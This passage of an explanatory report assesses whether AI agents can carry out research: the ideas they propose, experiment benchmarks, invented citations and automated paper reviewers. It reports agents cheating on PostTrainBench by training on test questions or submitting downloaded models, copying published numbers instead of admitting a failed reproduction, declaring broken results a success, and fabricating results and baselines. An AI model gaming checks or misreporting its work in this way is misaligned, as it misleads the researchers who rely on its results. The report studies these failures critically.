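Ideas did repeat in other tests, though. Two of Fujimura's development runs used the same model and almost the same instructions for choosing a question. Seven candidate questions from one run closely matched candidates from the other, although neither agent could see the other's work. In the five evaluation runs, the agent listed the same set of satellite embeddings every time and used it in four of the papers, partly because the procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to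 check against. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) had Claude Haiku, a small model, suggest one research direction to each of 24 researchers, and four of them received repeated ideas.

Both explanations seem partly right. Changing the instructions can move agents to a completely different subject, but within a subject they still tend to cluster around the same ideas. A system could do better by generating many ideas and keeping those that are both unusual and important. That would require a reliable judge of importance, and the evidence that AI judges can fill this role is poor.

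AI systems' tendency to propose similar ideas may matter less for the forecast than it first appears. A researcher who brings her own problem needs one idea that works rather than a varied collection. The same is true of open problems in mathematics, where AI systems have made advances on questions that people already cared about. The clustering becomes more of a problem when many researchers ask the same few models similar questions, because several of them may get the same idea and only one can publish it first.

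## Can agents carry out the experiments and the analysis?

Agents can now do most of the practical work in a computational experiment. They install software, write and debug code, rent processors and collect results. In the shadow evaluations, they did all of the engineering without human help. They are much less reliable at choosing an experiment that can answer the question, or at noticing when the experiment they ran differs from the one they planned.

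The table lists four of the main tests of this work, all with verifiable tasks. Each test has its own scale, so a 39 on one can't be compared with a 36 on another.

| Test | The agent's job | Best agent at launch | Best later score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Rerun a published study's code | 21% (2024) | 95% (December 2025) | 100% is possible |
| PaperBench | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 27% (2025) | – | 41% for human experts |
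| PostTrainBench | Train a small language model for a particular test | 23.2 (March 2026) | 39.0 (November 2026) | 51.1 for the developers' own versions |
| MLS-Bench | Improve one part of a machine-learning method | 36.0 (May 2026) | – | 42.6 for the best human methods |

Only CORE-Bench is close to its ceiling.

### Rerunning a published study

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine whose code is known to run. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a network's accuracy after ten rounds of training. It fails a paper if it gets any answer wrong. People find this work difficult too. In a 2022 challenge, researchers could completely reproduce only 18 of 28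 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

The benchmark's developers announced the 95% score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, but a better model was only part of the reason for it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the developers' own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The rest of the increase came from correcting the grading, which had marked some right answers wrong, and from dropping a task whose data had disappeared from the web. The older Opus 4.1 did better in the developers' scaffold than in Claude Code, so the scores depend on the combination of model and scaffold. The Opus 4.5 run cost about $87, or less than $2 per paper, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Code*.

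Real papers are often harder to reproduce than these. The developers left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run, and they asked about a few results rather than the whole paper.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, but got every task right in only 78.0% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8%, partly because it often couldn't fix missing packages or file paths that only worked on the original author's computer.

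The gap between 93.4% and 78.0% is about what independent errors would produce, since the papers average four tasks each and 0.934⁴ is about 76%. At the same error rate, a paper with 20 results would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time. A researcher who receives a paper from an agent doesn't know which numbers are wrong, so even a fairly low error rate leaves her a lot to check.

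Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten tasks that were impossible to complete because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all of these when they had only the study's files. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the mistake is worrying because an agent writing its own paper also has an expected answer, its hypothesis.

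PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write the code for the experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues cite scores of 27% for AI models and 41% for humans, but those models are now old, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

### Training a better model in ten hours

RE-Bench compares agents directly with human experts. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as seven research-engineering problems with time limits and automatic scoring. When METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, released it in 2024, the best agents beat the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored higher when both had more time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result mainly shows that a lead on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

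*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is newer and tests agents on post-training, a job that AI companies do themselves. A company first trains a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-trains it to make it a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* gives an agent a small base model, a test to improve its score on, one graphics processor, web access and ten hours. The agent has to find its own data and write its own code.

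In one run, Opus 4.5 tried to train a model to write code using 203,178 examples. The program timed out after nearly six hours, with training only 38% complete. Working under a deadline, the agent sensibly cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training, fixed an unrelated software error and then trained again on 30,000. The model's test score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

At launch, the best agent raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2, but Rank and colleagues reached 18.1 without any training by showing the base models a few worked examples. Some of the agents' gains probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

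The newer scores are harder to explain this way. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 39.0 for its own system running GLM-5.2. The higher score closes about 72% of the gap between the base models and the official post-trained versions, up from 36% in March.

Progress is uneven across tasks. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official versions at calling software functions correctly, averaging 94.4% against 85.0%, but did much worse on competition mathematics (7.5% against 29.2%) and creative writing (26.4% against 70.2%). The comparison is unfair to both sides, because the companies used thousands of hours of computing but had to produce a model that was good at everything rather than at one test.

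Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. The benchmark uses a language model to detect cheating and gives offending runs the base model's score. In a research paper, the same behaviour would produce a fabricated result, and readers would not have a similar check to detect it.

*TrainExplorer* also finds that agents tend to stick with their first training strategy and to change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The developers built a system that plans from a library of over 300 papers and changes one component at a time. On the smallest base model, its score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning, and to 34.2 without the single-change rule. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that improved scores by organising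 the agent's work. A scaffold can therefore enforce some good experimental practice, at least when the agent already has a fixed test to aim at.

### Inventing a method that works elsewhere

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can invent methods rather than just tune one model for one test. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent starts with the code for at least three human-designed methods and can edit only one component, such as the loss function. A program then evaluates the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

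On each measure, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. The program combines the scores from the different settings with a geometric mean, which heavily lowers the result for a method that fails in any one of them. Scores of 64, 64 and 1 have an ordinary average of 43 but a geometric mean of 16.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five agents on the full benchmark, scored 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. The best human methods averaged 42.6, though Opus 4.6 beat them in optimisation and robotics. But experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined methods they had seen and presented the result as new.

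These models date from spring 2026, and the limit of three tests was tight. More attempts helped on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. When Lyu and colleagues ran a longer evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and varies the best attempts, scores held steady or improved in the settings the agent could see but fell in the one hidden from it.

Another experiment looked more like real research. On five tasks about training language models, the agents could replace two full-size training runs with up to 20 smaller runs, choosing the model size and the amount of data each time. Researchers do this constantly because full runs are expensive. Four of the five agents did worse with this option than without it, though five tasks is a small sample. Small runs only help if the agent can judge what their results imply about a large model.

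Agents sometimes find methods that generalise. In the latest version of their paper on AutoScientists, Gao and colleagues report that their agent teams developed a method for predicting how strongly variants of one protein bind to another, which improved on the best existing model by 12.5%. The same method, unchanged, improved on the previous best by 6.5% across all 217 datasets in a protein benchmark. The smaller gain suggests that the method was partly tailored to the first problem, but much of it carried over.

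### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies report bigger changes than the public benchmarks show, but outsiders can't easily check their claims. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. It reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

This is a large improvement on a verifiable task. But the size of a speed-up depends partly on how slow the original code was, and faster code doesn't speed up the rest of a project. If training takes half of a project's time, making it 52 times faster roughly halves the total.

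Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research work more broadly. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. Such a steep rise probably reflects a real change in how the company works, but the 26% depends on what the models counted as leading.

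Companies have also given agents whole research projects. Anthropic has used automated researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Kirgis and colleagues summarise one such experiment, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which agents work in parallel to improve how a stronger model learns from a weaker one. The agents reportedly outperformed humans whose effort was limited. Although the project ran for a long time, the agents still had a score to improve, which was the stronger model's performance.

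OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this contribution. The claim may well be true, but it is hard to know what work the agent replaced without a description of what the researchers did themselves.

### Four attempts at a paper

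*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper using agents that had to carry out their own plans. Only one attempt led to a finished paper. The six agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the failures are those of 2025 models.

The three ideas that failed needed complicated model training or several agents learning to coordinate. The fourth only required collecting a language model's answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. The hypothesis was that the answers would vary more when a user tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. They didn't, because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time. This explanation became the paper's main finding, and Agents4Science accepted the paper as a borderline case. People had chosen the ideas, adjusted the prompts along the way and toned down the claims.

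The team describes six recurring problems:

- The agents used outdated software from their training data, even when the instructions named a newer alternative.
- They simplified the method when they ran into technical trouble.
- They forgot earlier decisions and settings over long runs.
- They announced success when the results were obviously broken, such as an error of exactly zero.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field. One setting would have required far more computing than the six-hour limit allowed.
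- They had poor scientific taste, and ran experiments too simple to support a conclusion.

The team found these problems by watching four projects and didn't measure how common they were. Newer agents seem to have mostly overcome the software problems, but those in the shadow evaluations still forgot instructions and chose poor tests.

### When the experiment quietly changes

The second problem, which the team calls implementation drift, is especially dangerous because the code can still run perfectly afterwards. One failed project was about a planner that looks ahead through a tree of possible actions and learns from how its choices turn out. When the training loop kept timing out, the agent simplified the program step by step instead of finding the cause. It ended up with a standard actor-critic design, in which one part of a network picks actions and another estimates how good they are.

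An actor-critic is a good method, but it lacks the tree search that the project was supposed to test. If the agent had trained it successfully and reported its scores as the planner's results, the scores would have been real but wouldn't have supported the paper's conclusion. This is why ScientistTwo's check for differences between the code and the written method is useful.

The PostTrainBench agent that cut its training data from 203,178 examples to 20,000 did something very similar. That was the right decision there, because the only goal was to raise the score by any legitimate means. When the goal is to test a hypothesis, a simplification can change the question. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles may therefore need closer supervision in open-ended research, because it will usually produce a working result, which may not answer the original question.

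Poor analysis can do similar damage. In another case, the baseline scored 95% below its published level, but the system went on testing its hypothesis. A competent researcher would have stopped to look for the bug, because outperforming a broken baseline is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why a failed experiment may prove very little

An agent can also run an experiment exactly as planned and learn almost nothing because the experiment is too small. Kirgis and colleagues found that both of their agents presented negative results as real findings when the tests were underpowered, meaning they would probably miss an effect even if it existed.

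Suppose a new training method raises a network's average accuracy by 1 percentage point. Accuracy varies between runs because of the random seed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent trains five networks with each method and compares the averages.

The standard error measures how much chance typically affects the difference between the two averages. With *n* runs per method and a standard deviation of *σ*, it is

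*σ × √(2/n)*

Here the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.26 points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 2.5 points. The true improvement is only 1 point, so the agent will miss it about 88% of the time. When the agent does detect an improvement, it will almost always overstate its size, because only a measured gain of 2.5 points or more counts as significant.

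Now suppose the agent thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the method gave this improvement and a 50% chance it did nothing. A useless method produces a null result 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability that the method works is

*0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.95) ≈ 48%*

The agent has trained ten networks and moved from 50% to 48%. Larger experiments do better:

| Runs per method | Difference needed for significance | Chance of missing the real effect | Probability the method works, after a null result |
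|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 88% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 65% | 41% |
| 63 | 0.7 points | 20% | 17% |

(This treats the standard deviation as known. An agent that has to estimate it from ten runs will miss the effect slightly more often.)

An agent that drops an idea after five runs is therefore mostly guessing. If it drops six ideas in a row this way, it may discard a good one and then write a paper that confidently explains why none of them work. In the alphaXiv experiment, most abstracts that reported no significant effect contained the same error in interpretation.

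Agents can calculate in seconds how many runs an experiment needs, and a scaffold could require this before every experiment. Deciding the smallest improvement that would matter is harder, and halving it quadruples the number of runs. In MLS-Bench, people decided which tasks needed repeated runs before any agent started work. More runs also can't fix an experiment on the wrong data. Repeating the tests on artificial shifts would not have shown the TabPFN agent whether its alarm would work on real ones.

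## Can AI systems search the literature and write the paper?

AI systems can usually write individual sentences easily. They are much less reliable at finding the earlier work that matters to a paper, describing it correctly, and explaining the new work so that a reader can follow it.

Automated reviewers tend to support the assumption. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) used ScholarPeer to review 75 papers by five end-to-end systems. Clarity got the highest average score for every system (2.5 to 3.1 out of 4), while soundness averaged 1.1 to 2.3. The experts in the shadow evaluations rated clarity lower. Africa gave the personas paper 1 out of 4 for clarity, the lowest of his scores for it, and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 2 out of 4. They were reviewing different papers, but a language model may also find dense prose easier to read than a person does.

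### How references get into a paper

An AI system that writes references from memory may cite papers that don't exist. It can instead search a database and cite what it finds, as The AI Scientist does.

ScientistOne, an earlier system from the Google group behind ScientistTwo, does this more thoroughly. It starts from a few papers, follows their citations to find related ones, and reads up to 100 in full. In its notes for the paper, it tags each factual statement with a source. Once it has a draft, a checking agent compares each statement about earlier work with the cited paper's abstract.

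An AI-written paper can cite a work that doesn't exist, cite a real work that doesn't support the sentence, or leave out a work that any expert would expect to see. The LSTM study, for example, left out the paper that introduced the LSTM.

### Invented references

Looking up references makes a large difference. Meng and colleagues ran all five systems on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences mostly come from the software around it:

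| System | Main source of references | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | The model's memory | 42 of 201 (20.9%) |
| AI-Researcher | The model's memory | 21 of 222 (9.5%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | Database searches and a list written by people | 3 of 196 (1.5%) |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Database searches | 0 of 159 |
| ScientistOne | Database searches | 0 of 337 |

AutoResearchClaw's three errors were all the same entry, which came from the human-written list and gave a real paper a title it never had. Meng and colleagues designed both the audit and the winning system, but people checked the flagged references by hand, and a rival system also scored zero.

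Nam and colleagues report a similar result for ScientistTwo. Without a reference check, 19 of its 1,840 references (1.0%) were invented. When a language model searched for the references and corrected the ones it couldn't find, none of the 1,814 references were invented. This is the developers' own figure, but the sample is large enough to be informative. If one reference in 600 were invented, a sample of 1,814 would contain no invented references only about 5% of the time.

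Even a 1% error rate matters when a paper has about 37 references. If the 19 invented references were spread at random across the 50 papers, about a third of the papers would contain at least one. ICLR and NeurIPS treat an invented reference as grounds for rejection.

Searching a database isn't enough, because a model can still corrupt a reference while processing the search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), Hell, Vovk and colleagues found many such errors in models from mid-2025 that could search the web. Only 3% of the references they checked were to papers that didn't exist, but 64% had at least one wrong detail, such as the year or the link. ChatGPT Pro 5.5, a 2026 model, made neither kind of error, though they tested it on only one project.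 A program can avoid the problem by copying the database record directly instead of having the model retype it.

### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are also getting into published papers, presumably because people use AI in their own work and don't check the results. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three leading language-processing conferences and their workshops. They found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences, the share was 3.7%. The Decoder reported a lower share, roughly 1%, for NeurIPS that year, but the methods differ.

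These counts are minimums, because Sakai and colleagues only checked references that looked suspicious. They also warn that an invented reference doesn't prove that the author used AI, since people can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked at 111 million references and measured how much the share they couldn't trace had risen since before language models became common. By August 2025, it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv and 1.91 percentage points on SSRN, a server for social science papers. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied. Journals don't catch most of them. In biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

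Fabricated references were still becoming more common in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

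The problem is getting worse even though the best systems have almost solved it. These figures depend on how many people use AI and how carefully they check its output, so they're a poor guide to what a well-designed system can do.

### Real references that don't support the claim

The audit that ScientistTwo passed checks only whether cited papers exist, which a database can confirm. A database can't confirm that a paper supports the sentence that cites it, so ScientistTwo could have zero nonexistent references and still have many misleading citations.

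*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gives some idea of how common these are. Three models answered open questions in biomedicine, and an AI judge compared 4,649 of their real citations with the claims they were attached to. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. This doesn't show that AI is worse than human authors, who also miscite papers, but a researcher would need to check many of these references before relying on them.

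One important claim in a research paper is how close earlier work comes to its question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, a set of papers for each question. The systems claimed 38 times that one of these papers nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The sample is small, but a system that makes this mistake could abandon an original idea.

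Having the systems check their own claims seems to help. They rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. ScientistOne's checking agent does something similar, but it compares statements only with abstracts, so it can't properly check claims about details deep in a paper.

### Missing key work

Looking up papers also doesn't ensure that a system finds the right ones. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the pattern, based on 102 articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume".

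Five AI tools searched for the same articles. The best, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and the worst found 7. Together they found 57. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in any depth.

The main obstacle was access. After the team logged in through a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Some barriers were unrelated to subscriptions. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, whose articles are free to read after a year, because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Access should be less of a problem in machine learning, where most papers are free on arXiv, than in fields where journals charge for it.

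Searching for an exact phrase is also easier than deciding which papers a new project needs. Hell and colleagues studied the harder task with eight physics projects, each led by an expert who picked the most important references. The mid-2025 models' choices overlapped with the experts' by less than 6%.

That figure understates how well the models did, because a paper counted as a match only if the expert and the model also put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". The models also found useful papers that the experts had missed. When the team combined each expert's list with that of ChatGPT Deep Research, 36% of the entries were relevant papers that only the AI had found, and only 6% were irrelevant. But the AI working alone would have missed the 53% of entries that only the expert had found.

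Later systems still have low coverage when the standard is an expert's full bibliography. In a test of literature reviews, *ScholarStack* (2026) reports that its own system had the best coverage, recovering 18.2% of the references in surveys by experts. (Such figures are easy to misread. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that "citation recall" sometimes means the share of citing sentences that have proper support, which measures a different error.)

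In the shadow evaluations, the agents cited far fewer papers than the original papers did. The agent's version of the personas paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original. For the TabPFN paper, the counts were 36 and 69. Each agent worked on only part of the original paper's subject, so some of the gap is reasonable. The counts don't show whether the missing papers were important.

### From reading to a literature review

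Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three AI tools all 102 articles, so the tools didn't have to find them. Each tool correctly identified the 18 that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but also misclassified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as in-depth discussions. A tool that makes this mistake will have trouble identifying which papers matter to a reader.

The tools then wrote summaries of the research, and two experts graded them without knowing which tool had written each one. The experts found the summaries largely accurate but not very insightful. One of the experts was Schultz, who may have preferred his own account. Still, *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a similar review, which seemed competent at first but discussed the readings too generally.

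A related-work section has to summarize earlier studies accurately and explain what they left unanswered and why the new study helps. The shadow-evaluation agents also had trouble with this. They had read widely, but Kirgis and colleagues say the agents' final papers engaged with the literature only shallowly.

### Fluent sentences, correct format and a readable argument

Current models can write grammatical, professional sentences. But both shadow-evaluation papers ran over the page limit, which should be easy to avoid because a program can count pages. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15.

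AI systems have more trouble writing an argument that a reader can follow. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the TabPFN paper, and complained about irrelevant engineering details. Africa called the personas paper "dense and heavily hedged". Even the agent's own reviewing helper flagged "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

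That last complaint probably arose because the agents had spent many rounds adding caveats, which left the text full of replies to objections the reader had never seen. A human author would usually cut the weak claim or restructure the section instead.

A readable paper can still misreport the research. *Beyond fabrication* examined 53 numbers in agents' papers that the evidence didn't support. Of these, 47 were real values in the wrong place, such as a baseline's score in the row for the new method, or one run's result in place of an average. Meng and colleagues found that The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported the best score from any stage of its experiments. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code had scored 22.79.

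Exaggeration is harder to catch than a wrong number. ScientistOne wrote three papers on the same problem of balancing work across processors, and ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, scored them 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute much of this kind of variation to the writing, because the rejected papers made claims such as "near-optimal" that the checking agent didn't catch. If they're right, the writing can decide whether a paper succeeds, at least with an automated reviewer.

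### Do newer models or an editing pass fix this?

The shadow-evaluation papers got low clarity scores, apparently even after the agents had rewritten them for readability. Kirgis and colleagues report only one clarity score per paper, so it's unclear how much the rewrite helped.

Stronger models probably help, given how much worse the prose was without extended reasoning, but the GPT-5.6 Sol run still had formatting problems.

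The best evidence that a system can write well comes from ScientistTwo. Nine human reviewers rated its introductions, including the discussion of related work, 4.2 out of 5 on average. When they compared them with the human-written introductions, the average was 3.1, where 3 means equal. However, ScientistTwo started from a published paper that had already explained the problem and discussed earlier research, which made the introduction much easier to write.

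For a researcher who only wants a draft, clumsy prose is a smaller problem than a bad experiment, because she can rewrite it herself. But she has to be able to tell what the agent did. Africa said that the hedging often obscured this, and she would then have to go back to the code and logs before editing.

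## Can AI systems tell whether a paper is right and worth publishing?

If a language model could judge papers reliably, a researcher wouldn't have to check everything an agent gave her. The agent could write ten papers, throw away the nine worst and give her the best. Several end-to-end systems therefore include an automated reviewer, a language model that reviews and scores papers. By one common measure, the best-documented of these agrees with conference decisions about as well as a second human committee would. But it approves about half the papers that conferences reject.

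### Five reviews and a final decision

The AI Scientist's reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and reads only the finished PDF. Yamada and colleagues tell the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and give it the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

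The model reviews the paper five times independently. It then acts as an area chair, the senior conference reviewer who weighs the other reports, and writes a meta-review with the final decision. Five reviews should even out some of the random variation, but they can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

To test the reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a set from 2025 that o4-mini could not have seen in training. Their main measure is balanced accuracy:

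*(share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) ÷ 2*

Suppose a conference accepted 30 of 100 papers. A reviewer that rejects everything agrees with the conference on 70 papers, but its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A reviewer that accepts 24 of the 30 and rejects 42 of the other 70 gets (80% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 70%.

The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees:

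| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate (rejected papers it accepts) | False-negative rate (accepted papers it rejects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers of 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers of 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The drop from 69% to 66% could mean that o4-mini remembered some of the older decisions, but it is within the margin of error.

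On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. "On par with human reviewers" is therefore a fair description of their average accuracy, but not of the kinds of errors they make.

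Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact, since the human and automated figures come from different conferences. ICLR's decisions can also be wrong, so some of the automated reviewer's apparent errors may be good papers that ICLR should have accepted. I doubt this explains most of them, because the second NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers the first had rejected.

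### Why false positives matter when machines submit papers

An automated reviewer that is too generous does more harm when most of the papers it reviews are bad, as may be the case with papers from an end-to-end system. The next table applies the human rates and the automated reviewer's 2025 rates to 100 papers, first with 30 that deserve acceptance and then with five.

| Deserving papers out of 100 | Reviewer | Deserving papers accepted | Other papers accepted | Share of acceptances that are deserved |
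|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Human committee | 14 | 12 | 55% |
| 30 | Automated reviewer | 25 | 36 | 41% |
| 5 | Human committee | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| 5 | Automated reviewer | 4 | 49 | 8% |

In the last row, the automated reviewer accepts four of the five good papers, but also 49 that are not good. Its approval raises the chance that a paper is good from 5% to about 8%, so the researcher still has to read nearly everything it accepts.

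Repeated submissions make this worse, as they do with human reviewers. If the reviewer's errors are independent, it will accept at least one of four bad papers about 95% of the time.

A developer could require a higher score for acceptance, which would let fewer bad papers through but reject more good ones. How well this works depends on how well the scores rank papers, and the reviewer's AUROC on the 2025 set was only 0.65.

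The reviewer's weaknesses also affect other claims about The AI Scientist. Yamada and colleagues report that its papers score higher with newer models, based on this reviewer's scores. Newer models also write more polished text, so part of the rise may reflect better presentation. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside assessment of the original system, found that the system's reviews often made surface-level criticisms and missed deeper flaws in the method.

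### The same papers, with and without the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers judge a paper differently when they can see its code and data. The set-up, ResearchArena, gives a general coding agent a computer science topic and brief written guidance. The agent then finds an idea, runs the experiments, and writes and revises the paper.

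The three agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, ranging from compiler optimisation to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

Every paper went through three assessments. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the outside reviewer that accepted most of ScientistTwo's papers, received only the manuscript. Then all three agents reviewed the paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. They had to compare every number in the tables with the saved results and look up the references online. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected the paper, the files and the reviews. They concentrated on integrity, which they could check against the files, rather than novelty, which they considered subjective.

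Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and 102 papers by the end-to-end system FARS. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Papers | Text only | With code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | – |
| Rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | – |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| FARS | 5.06 | – |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

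Judged by their text alone, Claude Code's papers look about as good as a typical human submission to a leading conference. But these scores barely separate good papers from bad ones. Accepted human papers scored only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones, and scores within each group varied much more than that. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time.

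(Human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52 points between the two groups. That comparison flatters the humans, whose scores helped decide which papers got in.)

The Stanford reviewer doesn't give a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and labelled each one as an acceptance or a rejection. By their count, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 62%. The AI Scientist's reviewer had the same 52% false-positive rate on papers from that year. The Stanford reviewer accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 22% of those by FARS, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers but a smaller share of favourable reviews, which is a good reason to distrust the averages.

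One of Codex's papers shows how far the two kinds of review can differ. It tested whether Python answers marked as accepted on the website Stack Overflow still hold up as software libraries change, using only 12 test items. The text-only reviewer gave it 6.30, well above the average for accepted ICLR papers, while the agents that could see the files gave it 4.67.

### Three ways the papers failed

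The inspection found that weak experiments were the main problem for all three agents. Zhang and colleagues divide the failures into fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and mismatches between the plan and what the agent did. They count invented references separately.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
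| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution don't match | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The "fabricated results" category is broad enough to include a paper that gives the wrong value for a setting as well as one that invents its numbers. Kimi Code produced some of the worst cases, such as reporting scores for baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed.

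An experiment counted as underpowered if it used only one small dataset, one model size or one random seed when the question called for more. Codex's experiments were often underpowered because it planned only about six per paper and described many of its papers as pilot studies. That label was accurate, but the papers didn't establish much.

The third problem includes baselines that an agent planned but never coded, and ablations it promised but never ran. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time on the whole process, 4.1 hours compared with 13 for Claude Code.

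A reviewer needs the files to catch most fabricated results, but it can notice without them that a benchmark has 12 items. Codex put that number in the paper's title. So access to the code explains only part of the gap between the reviews. The text-only reviewer also seems to give too much credit to modest, clearly written papers with little evidence.

Scores by topic show the same pattern. The text-only reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on topics that need graphics processors, such as image generation, than on other topics, while the reviewers that could see the files scored them slightly or clearly lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more familiar-looking papers in these fields, but that the experiments go wrong more often. Better hardware didn't fix this. When Codex repeated those topics on eight much faster processors, its average score when reviewed with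 code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

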